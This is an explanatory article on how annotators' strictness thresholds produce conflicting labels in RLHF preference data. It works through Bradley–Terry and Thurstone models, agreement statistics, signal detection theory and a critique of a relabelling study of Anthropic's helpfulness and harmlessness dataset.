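# Annotator strictness thresholds and conflicting labels in RLHF preference data

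## What preference comparisons are and where strictness enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one, and training then makes responses of that kind more likely. Annotators often disagree, sometimes because they make mistakes or care about different things. Less obviously, two annotators can agree on the strengths and faults of each response and still label the pair differently, because one demands more before calling a response acceptable. An annotator's strictness threshold is how good a response must be for them to call it acceptable. Whether this threshold shows up in the data, and how it affects the trained model, depends on what the labelling form lets annotators express and how the training method uses their labels.

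### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers took a model that had already learned to continue text and trained it to imitate answers written by people. They then drew several responses from it to the same prompt and asked contractors, about 40 in all, which ones they preferred. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine responses at once, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Other projects show two responses at a time. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

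The next step is to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. After that, the annotators are no longer needed, and their judgments affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its scores. The objective usually also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text fairly close to its training data.

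Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the separate reward model, because the policy's probabilities relative to the starting model's can replace its scores. Their method (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It uses the same labels as RLHF.

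### The Bradley–Terry formula and its missing zero

Annotators supply winners and losers, and a reward model needs numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recount, originally served to rank sports teams from match results. It assumes that

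P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which amounts to looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

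The formula can describe a crowd's choices well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities implied by their reward models with people's actual choices. The two matched closely for models trained only on helpfulness judgements.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, A wins 73% of the time. If both scores drop by ten points, to −7 and −8, A still wins 73% of the time. Adding any constant c to both scores leaves the win probability unchanged, since (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. More comparisons don't help distinguish the two sets of scores, because both sets fit every comparison equally well.

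The constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the gap between them depends only on the prompt, i.e. r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for prompt x and response y. They prove that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the standard RLHF objective. Adding ten points to both responses where both are hopeless, and none where both are excellent, would therefore not change any predicted preference. This means a developer can learn from comparisons which response is better, but not whether either is good enough.

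Developers set the zero point of the scale by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by people averaged zero, which means a score above zero is better than the average human-written answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own responses, which makes training more stable. A score above zero then means "better than what the model usually writes", so a bad answer can score above zero if the model usually writes bad answers. The zero point is also arbitrary in the Elo ratings (a scale borrowed from chess) that researchers compute from comparisons between whole models. A chart of these ratings in *Constitutional AI* (2022) carries the note "only differences are meaningful".

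Sun and colleagues also spell out what one has to believe about annotators for the formula to hold, and this is useful for seeing where strictness could fit in. In their account each response has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator names whichever response has the higher total:

r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2

The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. If a harsh annotator marks every response down by the same amount, the two biases cancel, and the annotator picks the same winner as a generous colleague would. On this account, a pure difference in strictness doesn't affect the label when annotators must pick a winner. This rests on the strong assumption that people compare two responses just as carefully when they consider both unacceptable.

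### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers usually define a "better" response as one that is more helpful and more harmless, and often add honesty as a third criterion. Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, and a harmless model as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. These criteria can conflict, for example when someone asks for help with a burglary. OpenAI's researchers prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, then told annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. At one stage they also asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

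Bai and colleagues describe how Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), the resulting dataset was the first open one to set out these two objectives, which developers have since built into models such as Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers later relabelled the dataset to look for differences in strictness.

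Anthropic hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons.

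The harmlessness data, about 44,000 comparisons, came from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Workers picked the *more* harmful response, and the order was flipped for training so that the response they passed over counts as the better one. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they wanted workers to be free to push the models as far as they would go, and because some workers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply. They later somewhat regretted the choice. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, the models had few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and the researchers recommend that others collect the better response instead. A "chosen" response in this half of the data is the one a worker found less harmful than the alternative, so it may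 still be quite harmful.

Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues say they did not aim to define either word and hoped for diverse data and some wisdom of the crowd. They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful", discuss difficult cases with a core group over chat, and link to a guide that graded sample replies from "great" to "terrible". But workers had to decide where a new reply fell on that range. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so the dataset contains no ties.

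Individual workers' standards matter more than the size of the dataset suggests. When the researchers first looked for their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, without checking whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. One such worker's unusual habit of judgement could affect thousands of comparisons.

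### What a strictness threshold is

An annotator's strictness threshold is the level of helpfulness or harmlessness that this person requires before calling a response acceptable. A strict annotator requires more and a lenient one less. (The phrase "high threshold" is best avoided, since an annotator with a high threshold for harm might be one who insists on very harmless responses or one who puts up with a good deal before objecting.)

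Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. Response A names a worn washer as the likely cause and says to replace it. Response B says that taps drip for many reasons and suggests a plumber. Two annotators find A somewhat more helpful, and both notice that it doesn't explain how to replace the washer. The lenient annotator thinks A is good enough, while the strict one thinks neither response has answered the question. They agree about the text and the ranking but disagree about how much a response must include to be acceptable.

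Several other things can produce conflicting labels, and strictness differs from each of them:

- A labelling mistake is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look, whereas a strict or lenient annotator would stand by theirs.
- A difference of taste arises where the right answer depends on who is asking, as when one response suggests a museum and the other a beach.
- A criteria disagreement means that annotators care about different qualities, such as brevity and detail, while a difference in strictness means that they want different amounts of the same quality.

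*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinctions, based on a study in which three annotators relabelled part of the Anthropic data with options that included "both are good" and "both are bad". Those options matter because a threshold is a point on the scale, and a bare comparison shows only which response is higher on it. If asked only which response to the dripping tap is better, the strict and the lenient annotator would both choose A, and their labels would not show that their thresholds differ.

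### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators give the same label. Bai and colleagues checked about 320 comparisons and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures don't show that the instructions improved agreement, because the two projects used different prompts and responses, and the first figure compares researchers with workers while the second compares workers with one another.

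Raw percentages also flatter the annotators. Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse agreement. If a strict annotator labels 40% of pairs "both are bad" and a lenient one labels 10% that way, they will agree on this label by chance in 4% of cases (0.4 × 0.1). Summing these products over all the labels gives p_e.

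If two labels are used equally often, chance agreement (p_e) is 50%, so Anthropic's 63% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.26 and OpenAI's 72.6% to about 0.45. If four labels are used equally often, p_e falls to 25%, and the same 63% would give a kappa of about 0.51. Raw agreement rates from two-label and four-label forms are therefore not directly comparable.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If only two of three annotators give the same label, one of the three pairs agrees. The average share over all items is p_o, while p_e is calculated from how often the whole group uses each label. The relabelling by Yeh and colleagues had a kappa of 0.46, which is conventionally called "moderate" agreement.

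Both versions of kappa count every mismatch equally. If one annotator labels a pair "both are bad" and another labels it "A is better", they are counted as disagreeing as much as if they had named opposite winners, even though they may rank the responses identically. On a form with such options, kappa can therefore be low even if annotators judge quality in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how much of it they require.

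## How one pair of responses gets different labels

A small model shows how annotators who rank two responses in the same order can still give the pair different labels. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and it leaves out most of what goes on when someone reads a response. It makes three assumptions:

- Each response has a quality, a single number that every annotator reads correctly.
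- Each annotator has a strictness threshold and accepts any response whose quality reaches it.
- Each annotator has a smallest difference that they notice. If two responses are closer than that, the annotator can't tell which is better.

### One scale of quality

Suppose response A has quality 5 and response B has quality 4. The annotators use a four-label scheme, so they can name either response as better or call the pair "both are good" or "both are bad". Each of them checks the two responses against their own threshold and reports the result:

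- With a threshold of 3, an annotator accepts both responses and answers "both are good".
- With a threshold of 4.5, an annotator accepts A, rejects B, and answers "the first is better".
- With a threshold of 6, an annotator rejects both responses and answers "both are bad".

All three annotators agree that A is a 5, that B is a 4 and that A is better.

An annotator picks a winner only if their threshold falls between the two responses' scores, so fewer annotators pick one when the scores are close. For example, if the first response scores 5, the second scores 4, and annotators' thresholds are spread evenly from 2 to 7, then 40% of annotators will answer "both are good", 20% "the first is better" and 40% "both are bad".

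No annotator would name B the winner, whatever their threshold. They would have to accept B and reject A, which requires a threshold that is at most 4 and also above 5. The same goes for any pair, since the better response meets every threshold that the worse one meets. If annotators share one scale and make no errors, differences in strictness can turn a winner into a "both" label or vice versa, but they can't cause a reversal, in which two annotators name different winners.

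Annotators seem to differ more in how strictly they score items than in how they rank them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting aesthetic judgements. When annotators scored items one at a time on a five-point scale, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. They agreed more on rankings built from pairwise comparisons than on rankings built from these scores. Individual annotators' correlations with the group ranking ran from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The differences in average score may not all reflect strictness, since someone with a low average may simply avoid the top of the scale.

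*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, provides more direct evidence. For each of 400 situations, two annotators selected every candidate reply they found acceptable. They agreed on 88% of the individual replies. In 20 situations both rejected every reply, and in another 26 only one did. On a form with a "both are bad" option, disagreements like those 26 would probably lead one annotator to choose that option and the other to choose a different label. The annotators recorded only which replies they accepted, not why, so some of these disagreements may be slips or different readings of a reply.

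### Checking first or comparing first

The three annotators above checked whether each response was acceptable and then chose a label. Annotators could also start by comparing. On this order of judgement, they name a winner whenever they notice a difference, and they use their threshold only to choose between "both are good" and "both are bad" when they don't. The two orders predict different labels for the same pair:

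| Threshold | Checks acceptability first | Compares first, notices differences of 0.5 | Compares first, notices only differences of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | both are good | the first is better | both are good |
| 4.5 | the first is better | the first is better | either "both" label |
| 6 | both are bad | the first is better | both are bad |

If annotators compare first and notice small differences, their thresholds have no effect on this pair. If they compare first and miss the difference, the threshold decides which "both" label they use. (At 4.5 the model doesn't settle the label, because the threshold falls between two responses that the annotator can't tell apart.)

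When one annotator answers "both are bad" and another answers "the first is better", the explanation depends on whether they checked acceptability or compared the responses first. If both checked acceptability first, their thresholds differ. If both compared first, one noticed a difference that the other missed, and their thresholds may be identical. The order alone can also produce a conflict. Two annotators with a threshold of 3 will disagree if one checks acceptability first and answers "both are good" while the other compares first and picks a winner. Yeh and colleagues attribute conflicts between "both" labels and named winners in the Anthropic data to differing thresholds, but any of these explanations would fit the labels.

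Annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one annotator never declared one and another did in 25.7% of comparisons. Ties are also more common where differences are small, as the model assumes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. For a typical pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, and the rate was higher for more evenly matched pairs (the correlation between tie rate and estimated margin was −0.575). The Arena figures average over many prompts and voters, so they only indirectly support a claim about how one person judges one pair of responses.

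Some projects specify part of the order in which annotators apply criteria. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators saw a reference answer and could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". They had to consider correctness first, and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Two wrong answers get "both bad" on this form, even if one is better written. The label also covers items that annotators couldn't judge reliably, so it doesn't always mean that someone rejected both responses.

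*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) controls a different part of the order by collecting the overall verdict before the detailed ratings. Raters listened to two computer-generated speech samples in an Indian language and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The interface locked that answer, then asked them to rate the same pair on six more specific qualities. The researchers wanted to stop raters from basing their overall verdict on the detailed ratings. Raters could still reach that verdict either by checking each sample against a standard or by comparing the two, and the labels don't record which method they used.

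### How two criteria make a reversal possible

Strictness can reverse the winner once annotators care about two qualities that conflict. Suppose A has helpfulness 8 and harm 3, while B has helpfulness 5 and harm 1. Annotators rule out any response whose harm exceeds what they tolerate, and then prefer the more helpful of the responses that remain:

- An annotator who tolerates harm up to 4 keeps both responses and picks A.
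- An annotator who tolerates harm up to 2 rules out A and picks B.
- An annotator who tolerates no harm at all rules out both.

The annotators agree on all four numbers and consider the same two qualities in the same order. They differ only in how much harm they tolerate, so the lenient annotator picks A and a stricter one picks B.

This reversal is possible only because the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If A had harm 1 and B had harm 3, A would be both more helpful and less harmful. Any annotator who tolerated B would also tolerate A, and would prefer A for its helpfulness. Reversals caused by strictness should therefore be concentrated in prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, such as requests for information that someone could misuse, and should be rare in prompts about things like a dripping tap.

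Annotators can also be strict about helpfulness. Suppose they require a minimum helpfulness score and then choose the less harmful of the responses that meet it. If the minimum is 4, both responses qualify and they choose B. If it is 6, only A qualifies, and if it is 9, neither does. Being stricter about helpfulness can therefore change the choice from B to A, the reverse of the change caused by being stricter about harm. Predicting a label requires knowing what the annotator is strict about.

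A genuine disagreement about criteria can produce the same labels. Suppose annotators set no limit on harm and instead score each response as helpfulness − w × harm. With w = 1, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so A wins. With w = 2, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so B wins. This pair alone doesn't show whether the annotator who chose B has a low tolerance for harm or gives harm more weight. Raising A's helpfulness to 10 would distinguish the two. With w = 2, A would then score 4 and beat B, but an annotator who tolerates harm only up to 2 would still rule A out, because no amount of extra help makes up for harm above a fixed limit.

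The label also depends on which criterion an annotator applies first. An annotator who compares helpfulness first, and considers harm only to break ties, picks A however much harm they tolerate. Two annotators who both tolerate harm up to 2 can therefore prefer different responses if one starts with harm and the other with helpfulness. Developers can change this order in their instructions, as OpenAI did between collecting InstructGPT's training data and running its final evaluation.

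Strictness can also reverse labels indirectly, even when annotators judge quality on a single scale. In a forced choice, an annotator who rejects both responses must still pick one, and may not compare them carefully. Yeh and colleagues suspect that such annotators choose at random or by inconsequential details. If a third of annotators reject both responses and choose at random, while the rest choose the better one, about one label in six favours the worse response. Yeh and colleagues inferred this behaviour from the responses and new annotators' labels and did not observe the original workers choosing, so it is unclear how often it happens.

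### Random error and fragile pairs

Real annotators don't always give a pair the same label twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Participants could answer "much better", "slightly better" or "about the same", and consistency was so low for "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. The sample is small, and counting a switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" as an inconsistency slightly understates how consistent the participants were.

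Suppose that an annotator perceives a response's true quality plus a random error, drawn separately for each response from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 4.5, the annotator now accepts A (quality 5) 69% of the time and B (quality 4) 31% of the time. If the annotator checks acceptability first, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each label. They name A when they accept A and reject B, which happens in 0.69 × 0.69 = 48% of readings. They name B when they mistakenly reject A and accept B, which happens in 0.31 × 0.31 = 10% of readings. "Both are good" and "both are bad" get 21% each.

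The same calculation for other pairs and thresholds shows where labels are stable. The last column gives the chance that one annotator would label a pair the same way on two separate readings.

| Qualities of A and B | Threshold | A is better | B is better | Both are good | Both are bad | Same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 4.5 | 48% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 33% |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 16% | 2% | 82% | under 1% | 70% |
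| 5 and 4 | 1 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% |
| 7 and 2 | 4.5 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 98% |

Labels are least stable for close pairs near the threshold, because a small error in reading either response changes the label. A close pair far above the threshold is stable, since the annotator accepts both responses even after a fairly large error. A pair with one response on each side of the threshold is stable if the responses are far apart. An annotator is therefore least consistent on the same pairs where a moderate difference in strictness between two people would change the label, so a single conflict on such a pair is weak evidence that the two people have different thresholds.

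Random error also produces reversals without a second criterion. In a forced choice, the annotator picks whichever response looks better at that moment. With the same errors, B looks better than A 24% of the time, regardless of the annotator's threshold.

### Where the model comes from

The model uses an idea from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, noticed that people who repeatedly lift two similar weights sometimes judge the lighter one heavier. He explained this by supposing that the sensation of a weight varies around an average, as measurements do. According to *Rediscovering the Past* (1994), this was the first theory of mental judgement to apply Gaussian error to how people tell stimuli apart.

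The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), applied the same reasoning to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. In Thurstone's account, a specimen has a most common perceived value, and on any occasion an observer may see more or less in it than usual. If a and b are the values perceived at that moment, the observer judges A better when a − b is positive. The law links the distance between the two specimens to how often A wins:

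S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the fluctuations in their perceived values, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on a normal curve, to the share of comparisons A wins. In the forced-choice example above, A wins 76% of the time, so x is about 0.71. Both fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the square root is about 1.41, and the law gives a distance of 1, which is the correct gap between qualities 5 and 4. Like Bradley–Terry scores, Thurstone's scale has an arbitrary zero, so the law can't recover the 5 and the 4 themselves.

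Sun and colleagues show that their account of annotator bias leads to Thurstone's model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, if a normal distribution replaces the logistic one. They attribute the randomness to differences between annotators, each of whom would always give the same answer. Thurstone began with a single observer whose perceptions fluctuate, then extended his model to groups. He warned that this is safe only if the group isn't "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements. Annotators with harm tolerances of 4 and 2 are such a split group. They disagree systematically over A and B, so collecting more labels from them won't average out the disagreement.

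Thurstone also considered an observer's mood. Someone who feels more generous than usual may see a little more excellence in both specimens, which makes the errors in the two judgments positively correlated. In the forced-choice example, raising the correlation r from 0 to 0.5 increases A's share of wins from 76% to 84%, because the shared error cancels. It doesn't cancel when the annotator checks each response against a threshold. If the errors are entirely shared and the threshold is 4.5, the annotator answers "both are good" in 31% of readings, "both are bad" in 31% and "A is better" in 38%, and never prefers B. A shared change of mood has the same effect as moving the threshold, so on one scale it can't reverse the winner either.

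The opposite effect, contrast, occurs when an unusually good specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone thought this effect was slight for complex specimens such as handwriting. If it occurs with chatbot responses, an annotator might reject a response shown beside an excellent one but accept the same response shown beside a poor one. The model above rules this out by giving each response a fixed quality.

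Thurstone's law applies to comparisons in which the observer may not answer "equal", and Thurstone conceded that it probably isn't quite right for very small differences. Later statisticians allowed ties. As Yan (2014) explains in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a "threshold parameter". This parameter corresponds to the smallest difference the judge notices, not to how good a response must be, so two excellent responses could tie, and so could two terrible ones.

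The strictness threshold is closer to another of Thurstone's ideas, a model of graded judgements, which *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses* describes. In this model, the observer perceives a value on a continuous scale that is divided into categories by a series of boundaries. An annotator who only sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable has a single boundary, which is their strictness threshold. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, tested a version of this model by having two undergraduates sort eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, both under neutral conditions and with payoffs designed to bias their answers. The results did not depart significantly from the Thurstone model, but the study had only two participants, and loudness is much simpler than helpfulness.

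Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose a panel has already agreed which responses are acceptable. One annotator accepts 84% of the acceptable responses and 16% of the unacceptable ones. Another accepts 98% and 50%. If half the responses are acceptable, the annotators are right 84% and 74% of the time, so the second looks less capable. The theory computes two separate quantities from the acceptance rates:

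d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of acceptable responses that the annotator accepts, F is the share of unacceptable responses that they accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both annotators have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish acceptable from unacceptable responses equally well. The first has a c of 0 and the second has a c of about −1, which means the second is more lenient.

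These formulas require agreement on which responses are acceptable. In a memory experiment, the researcher knows which faces a participant has seen before, but chatbot responses often have no such record, and the annotators may disagree about exactly where the line falls. If the panel is lenient, a strict annotator will appear to reject good responses. The value of c then shows only how strict the annotator is relative to the panel, not whose standard is right.

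## What relabelling the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data found

Anthropic's workers had to choose the better response in each pair, so their labels don't show whether they considered either response acceptable. Yeh and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had new annotators judge some of the same pairs with the four-label scheme. The new annotators often disagreed, and the researchers attributed 37% of the low-agreement cases to differing thresholds, more than to any other cause. They first published these results in October 2024 and used them again in the 2025 position paper.

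### Choosing the pairs

To select pairs for relabelling, the researchers ran eight publicly available reward models over the dataset. For each pair, they counted how many models matched the original worker's label by scoring the chosen response above the rejected one. They sorted the pairs into four groups by this count and took 40 from each group.

| Committee's agreement with the original label | Share of the dataset | Share of the relabelled sample |
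|---|---|---|
| None of the eight models | 7.11% | 25% |
| Low | 18.66% | 25% |
| High | 37.16% | 25% |
| All eight models | 37.07% | 25% |

Half of the 160 pairs came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Sampling evenly across levels of committee agreement gave the researchers plenty of doubtful labels to study, but pairs with low or no agreement make up half of the sample and only about 26% of the dataset. The new annotators would probably reject a smaller share of the original labels in the whole dataset than in the sample.

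The committee was also not fully independent, because at least five of its eight reward models had learned partly from the Anthropic data. A sixth may have as well, since the paper lists no training data for the model that agreed with the Anthropic labels most often. A reward model tends to reproduce the labels it learned from, including some of the mistaken ones, so the committee probably agreed with the original workers more often than outside judges would have. The 7.11% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

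The models are also less accurate on hard comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, they scored between 77 and 89 overall but between 51 and 77 on the hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score about 50. The committee is thus least reliable on close pairs, where strictness should matter most. This affects how the pairs were grouped but not the new labels, which people supplied.

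### The new labels

Three members of the laboratory labelled every pair, giving 480 labels in all, and wrote down their reasons. They worked without a strict definition of "better", much as Anthropic's workers had. Each had to decide how good a response needed to be, so the study was well suited to revealing different thresholds. Its results are less informative about projects where detailed guidelines settle some of these questions in advance.

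The new annotators labelled about 25% of the sample "rejected is better" and another 25% "both are bad", so they did not endorse the original choice in roughly half of cases. "Rejected is better" contradicts the original worker, but "both are bad" may not, because a worker who thought the same had no way to record it.

The annotators agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.46). To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers examined the data with low agreement (a Fleiss's kappa below 0.4) and assigned each case to one of six causes. They did the same for pairs that most annotators had labelled "both are bad".

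| Cause | Low-agreement cases | "Both are bad" cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 4% | 36% |
| Mistake in the original label | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |

Plain mistakes are rare in the first column. In the paper's example of one, a user asks for date ideas other than board games. The chosen response is about board games, while the rejected response suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. In most of the low-agreement cases, the researchers thought each annotator had a defensible view.

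The zero for thresholds in the last column is roughly what one would expect. Annotators who answer "both are bad" have thresholds above the quality of both responses, but their labels don't show how far above. If the responses have qualities 5 and 4, an annotator who requires 6 and one who requires 9 will give the same label. A difference in strictness could still show up in pairs where two annotators rejected both responses and the third did not, so the zero isn't logically guaranteed.

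Differing criteria account for a quarter of the same column even though these annotators agreed, probably because people can reject a pair for different reasons. One of the researchers' codes for differing criteria covers annotators who point to different flaws, such as one response being incomplete and the other containing misinformation.

In the 2024 version, thresholds account for only 6% of the pairs where all eight reward models disagreed with the original label. This fits the one-scale model, in which strictness can't make anyone prefer the worse response, so a label that every reward model contradicts is more likely to come from something else. But that 6% is only two or three of 40 relabelled pairs.

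### What the researchers counted as a threshold difference

In the paper's definition, annotators have different thresholds when they agree about what the responses contain but disagree about how severe some aspect of them is. The researchers grouped four more specific codes under this heading:

- Harmfulness level: annotators disagree about how harmful the responses are.
- Potential harm: they differ in how much harm they think a response could lead to.
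- Tolerance for off-topic content: some put up with more of it than others.
- Grammar and spelling: they disagree about how much minor errors matter.

This is broader than a strictness threshold as defined here. Only tolerance for off-topic content clearly concerns how much an annotator requires. Two people who disagree about how harmful a response is may have the same limit but rate the response differently, one as a 3 and the other as a 1. Disagreement about potential harm is partly about facts, such as whether anyone could really use the information. Someone who cares little about spelling may be giving it less weight than other qualities, which would be a disagreement about criteria.

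Some conflicts attributed to differing criteria may instead come from differing strictness. In one published example, a user wants to use a dog whistle to get a reaction from the neighbourhood dogs. The chosen response discusses the political meaning of "dog whistle", and the rejected one explains what the whistle is. The researchers say that choosing between them requires a trade-off between harmlessness and relevance, but an annotator with a very low tolerance for harm would also pick the irrelevant response.

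So the 37% includes some disagreements that aren't about strictness, and the 29% for criteria may include some strictness disagreements. It is hard to tell which error is larger. None of the four codes covers how informative a response has to be, yet two of the three published examples of differing thresholds depend on that.

### The three published examples

In the example that best fits strictness, a user asks when Black Friday sales start. The chosen response says only that it depends on the business. The rejected one says that sales generally don't start until November, and adds a strange note that this isn't a joke. According to Yeh and colleagues, all the annotators thought both answers were correct but not very informative. The lenient annotators labelled the pair "both are good" and the strict ones labelled it "both are bad".

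This kind of conflict is the hardest to explain without strictness thresholds. No annotator picked a winner, so whatever order they judged in, they all had to decide whether the two answers were good enough, and they disagreed.

In the second example, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. In the chosen response, the assistant says it has no expertise and offers to put the user in touch with a service. The rejected response cites research on how students make friends and how people find jobs. The researchers explain that a strict annotator would call both unhelpful and choose "both are bad", while a lenient one would consider the chosen response slightly better.

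That account is plausible, but others would also fit these labels. An annotator who compares the responses first might pick the chosen one while thinking that neither is any good. Annotators could also disagree about the content. The research in the rejected response includes a usable hint, that friendships tend to start with a shared activity, and an annotator who noticed it might prefer that response.

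In the third example, from the harmlessness data, a user asks for help making a fake identity online. The chosen response gives instructions for changing the details and settings of an existing account. The rejected response offers to help set up an account with false information, then asks what the user means by a fake identity. Some annotators considered the chosen response harmless and labelled it better, while others thought both responses made harmful suggestions and answered "both are bad".

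The researchers say all the annotators were judging harmlessness and differed only in their thresholds. But the instructions in the chosen response wouldn't be much help in creating a fake identity. An annotator who realised this could call the response harmless without being more tolerant of harm than a colleague who took the instructions at face value.

The examples also use "high threshold" in opposite senses. In the two helpfulness examples, a high threshold makes annotators stricter, because they require more help before accepting a response, but in the fake-identity example it makes them more lenient, because a response has to be more harmful before they object. The 2024 version also has a confusing misprint in its explanation of the new-city example, where an annotator with a high threshold would find both responses "helpful" and therefore label them "both are bad". The main text of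 the 2025 paper has "helpless", which is evidently the intended word.

According to the 2024 version, threshold cases usually pair a "both" label with a named winner, as in the second and third examples. Conflicts like the one over Black Friday seem to be the minority. Annotators with identical thresholds could therefore also have produced most of the threshold cases.

### Weaknesses of the study

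With only three annotators, one unusually strict person could account for many of the threshold cases. All three came from the same laboratory and may share habits of judgement that crowdworkers don't have. A more varied group might have differed more in strictness. It might also have disagreed more about criteria, which would have reduced the share of conflicts due to thresholds.

The number of disputed pairs is also small. Given the label shares above, a kappa of 0.46 implies that any two annotators gave the same label roughly 60% to 66% of the time, so at most about 97 of the 160 pairs could have lacked a unanimous label. If all 97 counted as low-agreement cases, thresholds would explain about 36 of them and criteria about 28. That gap is about one standard error, so the study is weak evidence that thresholds cause more disagreement than criteria do. It is stronger evidence that both are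 much more common than plain mistakes.

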